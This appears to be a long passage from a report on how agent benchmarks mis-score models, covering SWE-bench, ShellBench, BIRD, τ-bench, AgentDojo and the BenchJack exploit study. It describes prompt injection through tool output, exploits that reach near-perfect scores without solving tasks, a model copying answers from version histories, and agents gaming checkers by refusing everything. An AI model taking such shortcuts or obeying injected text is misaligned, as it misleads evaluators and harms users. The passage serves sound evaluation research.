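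| `\Z` in one validator | Still accepted by the other | Accepted | Fail |
| Only letters and digits allowed, with `\Z` | Rejected | Wrongly rejected | Fail |

An agent could also pass by leaving the pattern alone and rejecting line breaks in a separate step, because these tests depend only on which usernames Django accepts. The trouble with SWE-bench is that many of its tests depend on more than the code's behaviour.

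### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in half a year, and OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

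OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution, and in 26 they were too wide because they covered things the description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

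The tests for a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, are too narrow. They import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers wrote as part of their fix but which the task description doesn't mention. A correct fix without that function crashes the tests before they check anything. The tests for a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, are too wide. The developers fixed three problems at once, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

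OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found difficult, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed. If nobody could solve those 82, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, barely more than models had already reached.

Some models did solve such tasks, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning includes a note that Django may have added it around version 4.1. The username task has leaked too. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both changed lines when given only the task's identification number. A model's score could therefore drop after fine-tuning because it has forgotten some published fixes, even if it is no worse at programming.

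The tests also accept some wrong fixes. Dong and colleagues looked at the top 30 agents on the official leaderboard, whose accepted fixes another research group had checked with stricter tests. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted fixes, which would reduce a reported score of 78% to about 64%. The share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across the agents, so an evaluator comparing two of them can't assume the error cancels out.

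OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks and a public set of 731 tasks. The best score on that set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

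If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Tests that accept incomplete fixes probably explain part of this. The audit has not led to an agreed replacement. OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks for testing models instead of adapting old bug reports. Meanwhile, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, features Terminal-Bench 4.0.

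### ShellBench: completion and safety together

A bug fix that passes both sets of SWE-bench tests is unlikely to have broken much else in the code. An agent with access to someone's emails and bills can do other kinds of harm, such as sending private details to the wrong person. ShellBench checks for such harm as well as whether the agent completed the task. Its main developer is the OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit whose OpenClaw software is also one of the five harnesses in the comparison.

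*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) presented the first results in November, from 53,100 runs with 12 models on 100 everyday tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 62.5%. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the comparison to 19 models and 84,600 attempts, and the best score is unchanged.

The tasks follow patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and spreadsheets, some of them outdated or contradictory. Ordinary code checks ten of the tasks. For each of the other 90, a language model judges the result against a list of true-or-false criteria, and the agent has to meet all of them to pass. Together, the lists contain 340 criteria for correctness and 381 for safety.

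Under grading this strict, a small omission can fail an attempt. In one task the agent has to choose a restaurant for an evening out and name the files that settled the budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed solely because they did not name the required files. A fine-tuned agent that learned to list its sources could raise its score on this task from 26% to 87% without choosing restaurants any better. Of the 90 judged tasks, 77 have a criterion of this kind.

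Across all attempts, 17.1% failed at least one safety criterion. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% did, so without safety checks the benchmark would have reported an average success rate of about 48% instead of 43%. The safety failure rate varies widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro have similar success rates, 37.0% and 35.4%, but Qwen failed a safety criterion in 22.9% of its otherwise correct attempts, compared with 6.8% for Kimi.

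An agent can fail a safety criterion without taking a harmful action. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts failed a criterion against recommending duplicate payments or wrong invoice totals. In another task, 76% failed a criterion requiring the day's plan to cover a child's school pickup, which an agent could fail just by leaving the pickup out. Koc and colleagues point out that the criteria don't measure how severe or likely any real harm would be.

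The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models compared, and came third. When people graded a sample of the same decisions without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes and 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they agreed with only 10 of 17 fails. The sample is small, but it suggests that the reported safety failure rates are too high. Nobody compared verdicts on whole tasks, where a single wrong "fail" is enough to reject a good attempt.

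It is better to report a fine-tuned agent's completion and safety rates separately, because one combined rate doesn't show whether the agent has become less capable or less safe. BenchFlow's *ClawsBench*, a test of office assistants, does this. Claude Opus completed the most tasks of the six models tested, 63%, but also tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions, 23%.

### Tasks on which a small model can show a loss

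Terminal-Bench's developers keep making it harder so that it can separate the strongest models. Fine-tuning researchers often work with much smaller models, such as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues trained, and these would probably score close to zero on the newest suites. Even GLM 5.2, a large open model, solved only 5.1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0. Terminal-Bench-Science, a related suite of 70 tasks from scientists' own research, is just as hard. Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0% of its tasks and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 3.3%.

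A score that low leaves almost no room for a drop, and a model that starts at zero can lose any amount of ability without changing its score. Each model had three attempts at every science task, so Luna's score means 7 successes in 210 attempts. If fine-tuning halved Luna's success rate, the expected number of successes would be 3.5. But a model whose true rate was still 3.3% would also get three or fewer about 8% of the time, assuming independent attempts. For a model that succeeds half the time, the same halving would reduce successes from 105 to about 52, far more than chance could explain.

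Older versions of a benchmark can be more useful here. Terminal-Bench's maintainers tested several models on both 2.1 and 3.0:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |

Version 3.0 separates Fable 5 from Opus 4.8 much better than version 2.1 does, as its developers intended. But version 2.1 is better for checking whether fine-tuning has damaged Luna, because Luna's score can fall by up to 76 points on it, compared with 14 on version 3.0.

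Benchmark scores depend on the pass mark as well as the tasks. Dong and colleagues rescored past runs on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When a model had to match the contest winner to pass, 89% of the 46 older models scored zero on every contest. That fell to 9% when a model only had to match the median human. With six pass marks per contest and credit for each one reached, no model scored zero. An evaluator can also set several pass marks for any other task that produces a measurable quantity, such as query speed.

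For models with a few billion parameters, short tasks that need one or two skills are the most practical. *TerminalWorld* mentions two older benchmarks of this kind, NL2Bash, in which the model translates English requests into shell commands, and InterCode, in which the agent runs a command and receives feedback. AgentBench's operating-system tasks are a little longer but also suitable, since Zhang and colleagues' model could already solve about a quarter of them before training. Short tasks may not reveal that a model has lost the ability to carry out a long plan, because it may still write good single commands. The easier Terminal-Bench tasks can help detect this loss if the model solves a fair share of them.

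Building such a set by running the original model once and keeping the tasks it solved can make a fine-tuned model look worse than it is. Suppose the original model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, and solves 20 of them in the first run. Its score on those 20 tasks is 100%, but a second run of the same model would solve only about ten. Even if fine-tuning left the model's ability unchanged, an evaluator who compared its new run with the original model's first run would see a drop of about 50 points and blame the training, when the drop came entirely from how the tasks were chosen. Evaluators can avoid this error by choosing the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the original model again with another.

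## Setting and checking database and business-record tasks

Benchmarks use two kinds of task to test agents on company records such as orders, bookings and accounts. In a query task, the agent has to find an answer, such as the number of unpaid invoices, and the checker compares it with the correct one. In a change task, the agent has to update the records, for example by cancelling an order, and the checker then checks that they are in the right state.

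### Query tasks and execution accuracy

In most query benchmarks the agent gets a question in plain English and has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for working with databases. Many different queries can answer the same question, so comparing their text would reject too many good ones. Instead, the checker runs the agent's query and a reference query written by a person on the same test database, and compares the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which they match. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, define the check for an agent's query P, a reference query Q and a test database D:

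EX(P, Q, D) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows, and 0 otherwise

A set has no order, so under this definition a query that should list the five largest customers from largest to smallest passes even if it returns them in a different order.

Suppose the test database has three orders, all delivered. Two are from Ann, for 120 and 150 dollars, and one is from Ben, for 80 dollars. The question is how many customers have had a delivered order worth more than 100 dollars. The right answer is 1, but a reference query that mistakenly counts orders instead of customers returns 2.

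| Agent's query | Correct? | Result | Verdict if the reference returns 1 | Verdict if the reference returns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts customers with a delivered order over 100 dollars | Yes | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| The same, but ignores whether the order was delivered | No | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Counts orders instead of customers | No | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| Counts customers correctly and adds a column with the total spent | Yes | 1, 270 | Fail | Fail |

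The query that ignores delivery passes against the correct reference only because the test data contain no undelivered orders. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives a similar example with a missing salary condition. It also notes that sparse test data make the problem worse, because many different wrong queries return nothing and therefore match.

One way to catch such accidents is to search for a database on which the two queries return different results. For example, if one query selects identification numbers above 1 and the other selects those above 2, only the first will return anything from a table containing just the number 2. Klopfenstein and colleagues automated this search for small databases and applied it to ten systems on BIRD, a popular set of questions about databases from 37 subject areas. The systems' accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2%.

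That fall reflects errors in the reference queries as well as mistakes by the systems. When the two disagreed, the reference was often the wrong one. One BIRD question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference was meant to exclude two normal test results, "-" and "+-", but its condition reads `!= '-' OR '+-'`, which excludes only the first. None of the ten systems wrote a query equivalent to it. On BIRD's own test database, the faulty reference and a correct query return the same date of birth, so the error can't be seen in the scores.

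### Wrong references in BIRD and Spider 2.0

Errors like this are common. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an AI agent to flag suspicious examples and had SQL experts decide which contained errors. They found errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's development set. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with much larger databases, they found errors in 76 of the 121 questions (62.8%) whose reference queries were public. The Spider figure is based on the reference queries from August 2025, which the maintainers updated that October.

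More than half of the faulty examples in each benchmark involved a misunderstanding of the data. In BIRD's school database, for instance, one column distinguishes schools from school districts, but the annotators labelled it "unuseful", and five reference queries about schools ignore it. Other mistakes are simpler. A Spider reference query for the weather around a point in the Persian Gulf swaps latitude and longitude, which moves the point to Ukraine. Seven Spider questions omit the requirement to delete quotation marks from the output, so an agent that answers them correctly as written fails.

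Estimates of the error rate vary because auditors differ in method and in what they count as an error. Jin and Zhu count ambiguous questions as errors, and these affected 78 of the 263 BIRD examples they found faulty. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random questions from BIRD's development set by hand and found 68 wrong references (34%). Their automated method estimates 37% for the whole development set and 27% for the original Spider, the predecessor of Spider 2.0. An earlier audit found an error rate of only about 7% in BIRD. BIRD's maintainers released a corrected version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors found in *SALUS*.

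Some systems on BIRD's leaderboard score above 80%. If the hidden test questions have as many errors as the development set, such a system must match an incorrect reference on at least 17% of all questions. It can do so by luck, as in the date-of-birth example, or by making the same mistake as the annotator.

Jin and Zhu measured the effect on rankings by correcting a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and rerunning 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. In five of the questions it gained, the original reference had counted duplicates, as the careless query above counts Ann twice. SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, fell from 56% to 52%. In two of the questions it lost, it had counted duplicates just as the annotators had.

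Two questions are weak evidence, but they suggest a problem for anyone who fine-tunes a model on examples written by the same annotators as the test. The model can learn the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, and its execution accuracy will then rise even if its SQL doesn't improve. A later drop in accuracy might equally mean that the model has stopped making those mistakes. Zhou and colleagues calculate that errors in BIRD's development set make differences of up to about five points between two systems unreliable.

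### From altered tables to customer service

When a task requires changing data, the checker compares the final state of the data with a reference state, so it needs no reference answer. AgentBench uses a simple version of this check for database tasks that insert or update rows. It calculates a hash of the altered table, a short code that depends on the table's entire contents, and compares it with the hash of the same table after the correct SQL command. The agent may use any commands in any order. If a single cell differs at the end, the hashes almost certainly differ too, so an agent that updates 99 of 100 rows correctly fails.

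In AgentBench, the agent gets the whole request at the start. Real customers reveal what they want bit by bit, and sometimes want things that the company doesn't allow. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in these situations, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has tools that read and change a database, and a written policy that it must follow. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

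In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to look up the order, find the cheapest alternatives, explain the restriction, quote $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange, and process the return.

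The checker multiplies two scores, each either 0 or 1:

reward = (final database matches the expected one) × (the agent's messages contain the required information)

In the Mei Davis task, the only change the agent may make to the database is returning the bottle, and its messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". It can read any number of records and use any wording around those strings. If it also changes her address, the final database won't match the expected one and the agent fails the task.

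This works only if each task has exactly one right final state. If the instructions didn't specify how Mei wanted her refund, the simulated customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates to find such gaps. Some tasks ask for something the policy forbids. Their expected database is the original one, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

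The check can also miss breaches of policy. The agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before processing a return, but the final database is the same if it skips this step. A success rate on τ-bench is therefore weaker evidence of rule-following than the presence of a policy suggests. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because common sense is enough for most of them. On the airline tasks, which have odd rules about baggage and membership levels, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline score is therefore better evidence of whether fine-tuning has made a model ignore written rules.

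### τ-bench's successors

In *τ-bench*, only the agent can act on the database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone troubleshooting tasks in which the customer has to do part of the work. For example, when a customer's mobile data stops working, the agent has to talk the customer through using simulated phone controls, such as a switch for airplane mode. A program combined small faults into 2,285 tasks, from which the developers selected 114. For each task, the program confirmed that the reference actions fix the problem and that the problem persists until all of them are complete.

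GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of the telephone tasks. Its success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it could operate the phone itself, so a low score may reflect trouble giving instructions more than trouble finding the fault. The checker for these tasks tests particular conditions, such as whether the phone has service, instead of comparing whole databases.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a set of banking tasks, with the bank's rules spread over 698 documents that the agent has to search. The documents also name 51 tools that the agent can't use until it has found them. A task needs 9.5 tool calls on average. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 25.5% of attempts, and no model got above 40% even when the researchers put the necessary documents into the prompt. Grading again checks the final database, and according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), only one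 of the 97 banking tasks involves a judging model.

The current version, τ³-bench, has 375 tasks across all four areas, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench*. *τ³-Bench*, the announcement by Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, reports corrections to older tasks, some of which had expected the wrong actions. Many of the corrections came from outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and others from contributors such as Anthropic. Scores from before and after the corrections are not directly comparable. τ³-bench also has a voice version, in which the customer may call from a noisy café on a bad line. Voice agents succeeded on 26% to 38% of these tasks, compared with about 85% for text agents with reasoning. The voice agents often failed at the start because they misheard a name or email address and couldn't verify the caller.

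### The simulated customer as a source of error

A bad line is a deliberate difficulty, but the model that plays the customer also introduces unplanned ones, for example by forgetting an instruction or asking for something the task doesn't include. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer. They classed a mistake as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

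| Tasks | Conversations reviewed | With any customer error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone support | 50 | 16% | 6% |

If the simulated customer makes critical errors equally often with other agents, a perfect agent would score about 87% on the airline tasks. The telephone customer probably makes fewer mistakes because its behaviour depends more on the state of the simulated phone and less on a long written instruction. Shi and colleagues instead limited the banking customer's freedom with explicit rules for key moments. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer says that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket.

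Replacing the model that plays the customer can change the agent's score considerably. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and tried four models as the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by more than three points, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the gap is as large as many differences that researchers report between agents.

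Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulated customer with people on 18 of the tasks. They had run GPT-4o five times on each task with a simulated customer and chosen three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20%. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the tasks it had always failed, and in 39.0% on those it had passed 60% of the time. The improvement on the hardest tasks may be partly a selection effect, as with coding tasks chosen from a single run, because an agent with a true success rate of 31% on a task has about a 16% chance of failing it five times in a row. Selection less easily explains the fall from 60% to 39%, though with three tasks per group, one unusual task could change the result a lot.

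An agent's success rate also varies between groups of people. The same agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testing with a simulated customer produces a single success rate, which does not show this difference.

A comparison of an agent before and after fine-tuning should at least use the same version of the same model as the simulated customer. Even then, the customer's errors may not cancel out, because fine-tuning the agent can change how often they occur, as it can with a judging model's errors. Simulated customers in τ-bench sometimes accept the agent's recommendations without checking them, and an agent that asks one question at a time may cause fewer misunderstandings.

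### AgentDojo and AgentDyn: two checks for one run

The customer in τ-bench may be confused but is not hostile. AgentDojo, released in 2024, tests agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker tampers with the text that a tool returns. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker might have added an instruction to the file to send money to somebody else.

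AgentDojo treats the user's request and the attacker's aim as separate tasks, each with its own check of the environment's state. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, one check tests whether the agent paid it and the other tests whether the agent sent money to the attacker. An agent that does both has completed the user's task but also fallen for the attack. A single combined score could not distinguish it from an agent that resists the attack by refusing to open any file and so is no use to the user.

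Running the user's tasks on untouched files, without any attack, gives an ordinary success rate, usually called "benign utility". AgentDyn, a 2026 fork of AgentDojo (a separately developed copy of its software), keeps this design and adds new tasks. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentDyn's banking, office work and daily life suites in fine-tuning experiments, because the same state checks can score both normal work and implanted actions such as transferring money or deleting a file. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, completed between 50% and 69% of the clean tasks, depending on the suite, which is high enough for a drop to be measurable.

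Two narrow checks can still miss an error that falls outside both. Suppose the agent pays the bill, ignores the attacker, and pays the rent twice by mistake. If one check covers only the bill and the other covers only the attacker's transfer, the run counts as a complete success.

### Records that should stay the same

To close that gap, a checker has to cover records that the task gives the agent no reason to change. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues requires this of any check that compares states, and also requires the checker to accept every final state that a successful agent could reach. These two rules are in tension, as a small example shows.

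A customer has two pending orders, 1002 and 1003, and asks the agent to cancel 1002. The database also has a contact log where staff may leave notes. Agent A cancels order 1002. Agent B runs an SQL command that selects orders by customer number instead of order number, so it cancels all the customer's orders. Agent C cancels order 1002 and records the customer's reason in the log, which the policy allows.

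| Check | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is order 1002 cancelled? | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does the whole database match the expected one? | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Does everything except the contact log match? | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The narrow check accepts an agent that cancelled an order without permission, and the strict one rejects an agent that did its job well. The third check gives the right verdict in both cases. It requires the designer to list what may vary and compare everything else exactly. This is safer than listing forbidden changes, since nobody can think of every record an agent might damage.

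Even the third check depends on the data. If the customer had only one order, Agent B's command would produce exactly the same database as Agent A's. Query tasks have the same weakness. One BIRD reference query looks for the slowest lap in a race but sorts the times as text, so a time of eleven minutes would come before one of two minutes. No lap in the data was long enough to reveal the error, so Jin and Zhu added one of eleven minutes. A designer of change tasks can likewise give every customer a second order, so that a command that changes more than the intended order produces a different database from the correct one.

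Some harmful actions leave the database unchanged at the end of the task. An agent might look up another customer's address and read it out, or cancel the wrong order and then restore it. Catching these actions requires checking the trajectory. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox, another benchmark with simulated users, evaluates intermediate steps and forbidden events as well as the final result. For an agent with access to customer records, a sensible first forbidden event would be opening the file of anyone other than the caller.

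## Testing the checker before trusting the score

Every type of checker covered so far makes mistakes, whether it compares text, runs tests, inspects a database or relies on a language model's judgment. Anyone comparing an agent before and after fine-tuning needs to know how often the checker is wrong and whether its error rate is the same for both versions. Simple automatic tests reveal some faults, but estimating the rest requires people to read trajectories.

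### Task validity, outcome validity and the checklist

A success rate is evidence of an ability only if the benchmark has both task validity and outcome validity. Each is an "if and only if" condition. Task validity links having the ability to doing the task, and outcome validity links doing the task to passing the check. Both can fail in two directions, and Zhu and colleagues give examples of all four kinds of fault:

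| Fault | Condition it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent without the ability can succeed | Task validity | An agent passes some of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing |
| An agent with the ability cannot succeed | Task validity | A WebArena website blocks an agent that sends too many requests |
| The checker accepts a task that the agent did not do | Outcome validity | A WebArena agent gives a travel time of 53 minutes instead of 63 and passes |
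| The checker rejects a task that the agent did | Outcome validity | A BIRD question asks for the country with the smallest population, and if two countries tie, the checker accepts only one of two reasonable queries |

The categories overlap, and Zhu and colleagues count the τ-bench problem as a violation of both conditions. The direction of an error matters more than its category when comparing agents. Shortcuts and false acceptances raise scores, while impossible tasks and false rejections lower them.

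Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns the two conditions into yes-or-no questions. The questions on task validity include whether the instructions specify software versions, whether the harness clears leftover data between tasks, and whether the agent can access the answers. The questions on outcome validity depend on the type of checker. For example, a checker that searches a reply for the right string should not accept a reply that lists every possible answer. A third part covers reporting, such as whether the developers publish statistical uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. That assessment dates from 2025, and developers have since revised several of the benchmarks, including WebArena and τ-bench.

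### Running the reference solution

A good first test is to run the reference solution through the whole process, with the same container, time limit and checker as the agent. If it fails, either the task is impossible or the checker rejects correct work. Running it several times also exposes tests whose result depends on timing. Four of the ten benchmarks, including WebArena, had no program that could solve all their tasks, so somebody would have to do the tasks by hand.

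Running the reference solution catches broken environments well. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that tells the agent to inspect a project's history with the program git, in a container where git is not installed. Any reference solution that followed the instruction would fail at once.

But the test cannot detect a wrong reference. BIRD's faulty reference queries all pass, because the checker gets its expected results from those same queries. The test also doesn't show whether the checker accepts other correct solutions.

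### Running an agent that does nothing

An agent that ends every session immediately should score zero. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, 6% on its shop tasks and 4.4% on WebArena. An agent based on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at roughly 35%.

The airline score is so high because many of the tasks involve requests that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent would look up the ticket, read the rules and refuse, but the checker gives the same score to an agent that says nothing.

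Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would not fix this, because real agents fail some of the impossible tasks by making a change they should have refused. The GPT-4o agent must have done so at least once, because it scored below 38%. Suppose an agent passes 12 of the 19 impossible tasks and 6 of the 31 possible ones, for a score of 36%. If fine-tuning then makes it refuse everything, it passes all 19 impossible tasks and none of the others, so its score rises to 38% although it is useless to customers. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would reveal the change. A developer could also require the agent's reply to contain the reason for refusing.

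Other trivial agents test for other shortcuts. One that replied with the entire contents of the database scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks, because a few tasks check only whether the reply contains a particular string. Such agents cost almost nothing to run, but of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, included results for a trivial baseline.

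Suspiciously good results from real agents can also expose a fault in the checker. While revising CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on vulnerable websites, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed the check for one kind of attack. They could do this without attacking the website, and success rates fell by 10% after the check was fixed.

### BenchJack: full marks without solving a task

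A harder test is to have an agent try to get full marks without doing the tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this test with a system called BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's software, search it for known types of flaw and build a working exploit. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only the information and actions available to a model during an ordinary run.

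In May 2026 they reported results for ten benchmarks, including WebArena, Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and AgentBench. BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit worked only on the database tasks. The flaws fall into eight classes:

| Flaw class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the checker share an environment |
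| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers |
| Remote code execution | The checker runs code that the agent supplied |
| Prompt injection of the judge | A judging model may treat the agent's text as instructions |
| Weak string matching | The checker accepts text that only superficially resembles the answer |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The checker tests something easier than the task |
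| Trusting untrusted output | The score depends on output that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

Isolation failures and misplaced trust in the agent's output were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores. BenchJack found fewer isolation failures than some other types of flaw, but a single isolation failure often exposes every task in a benchmark.

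Wang, Li and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks and ran BenchJack again. The repairs blocked nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the number of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on these four, and to zero on WebArena and on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first round. Benchmarks of this type run their tests in the same environment where the agent works, so securing them would take a redesign.

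A result of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, which depends partly on how good BenchJack is. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that the team's exploit, at an earlier stage of the project, scored 73% on OSWorld. By May the score was above 90%.

Most agents presumably try to do the tasks, so these results do not show that published scores are fraudulent. But some models take shortcuts without being told to. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories. If the same checker supplies both the reward in reinforcement learning and the test score, a fine-tuned agent may have learned a shortcut that the original model never used, and only its trajectories would show that this was why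 its success rate rose.

### Reading a sample of failures

Reading trajectories is slow, so an evaluator may want a language model to screen the tasks first. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built a system that reads each task's instructions, environment and tests and reports possible faults. They ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of all the tasks and in 20.6% of those from agent and tool-use benchmarks.

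The true shares could be higher or lower. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major faults, so some reports are false alarms. The system also missed 7 of the 21 substantive faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 addressed when they independently proposed fixes for 22 tasks. It found more major faults when it could read recorded trajectories as well as the task files, which is a good reason for people to read trajectories too.

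*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The benchmarks were WebArena, OSWorld, VisualWebArena (web tasks that involve images), WorkArena (tasks in office software from ServiceNow) and AssistantBench (questions about the open web).

| Benchmark | Wrong verdicts | Wrongly rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Real failures | Recorded failures |
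|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 23 |
| AssistantBench | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 23 |
| OSWorld | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 | 57 |
| VisualWebArena | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 23 |
| WorkArena | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| All five | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 | 150 |

WebArena's checker rejected one agent's correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery, a fault that a reference solution would have exposed before any agent ran. On AssistantBench, some agents got stuck on CAPTCHAs, so those failures are weak evidence about the agents' ability to answer the questions.

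Allowing for chance, the overall share of wrong verdicts is between 10.4% and 22.0%. The ranges for single benchmarks are wider. WebArena had 5 wrong verdicts out of 23, so its true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. WorkArena had none out of 24, but its true share could still be as high as about 14%.

The result also depends on who reviews the trajectories. Two language models judged all 150 trajectories, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed. One group considered 20.2% of the checker's verdicts on those 104 wrong, and the other considered 13.5% wrong. The models needed screenshots. Without them, one model found 8 false rejections instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

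The second audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, covered every recorded failure, rather than a sample, from four runs of GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks. Reviewers changed a verdict to success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements. They gave the most weight to the state of the website, then to the screenshots, and the least to the agent's own notes. They accepted equivalent answer formats, harmless extra text and lists in a different order, but not half-completed forms or answers without evidence. The corrections raised each run's success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

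Two tasks show how the reviewers judged borderline cases. In one, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It had worked out the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step, but then produced its final actions in an invalid format. In the other, the agent had to produce a sales report for February, but it entered the dates and stopped without running the report. The reviewers kept this second result as a failure, although the agent had claimed substantial progress in its notes.

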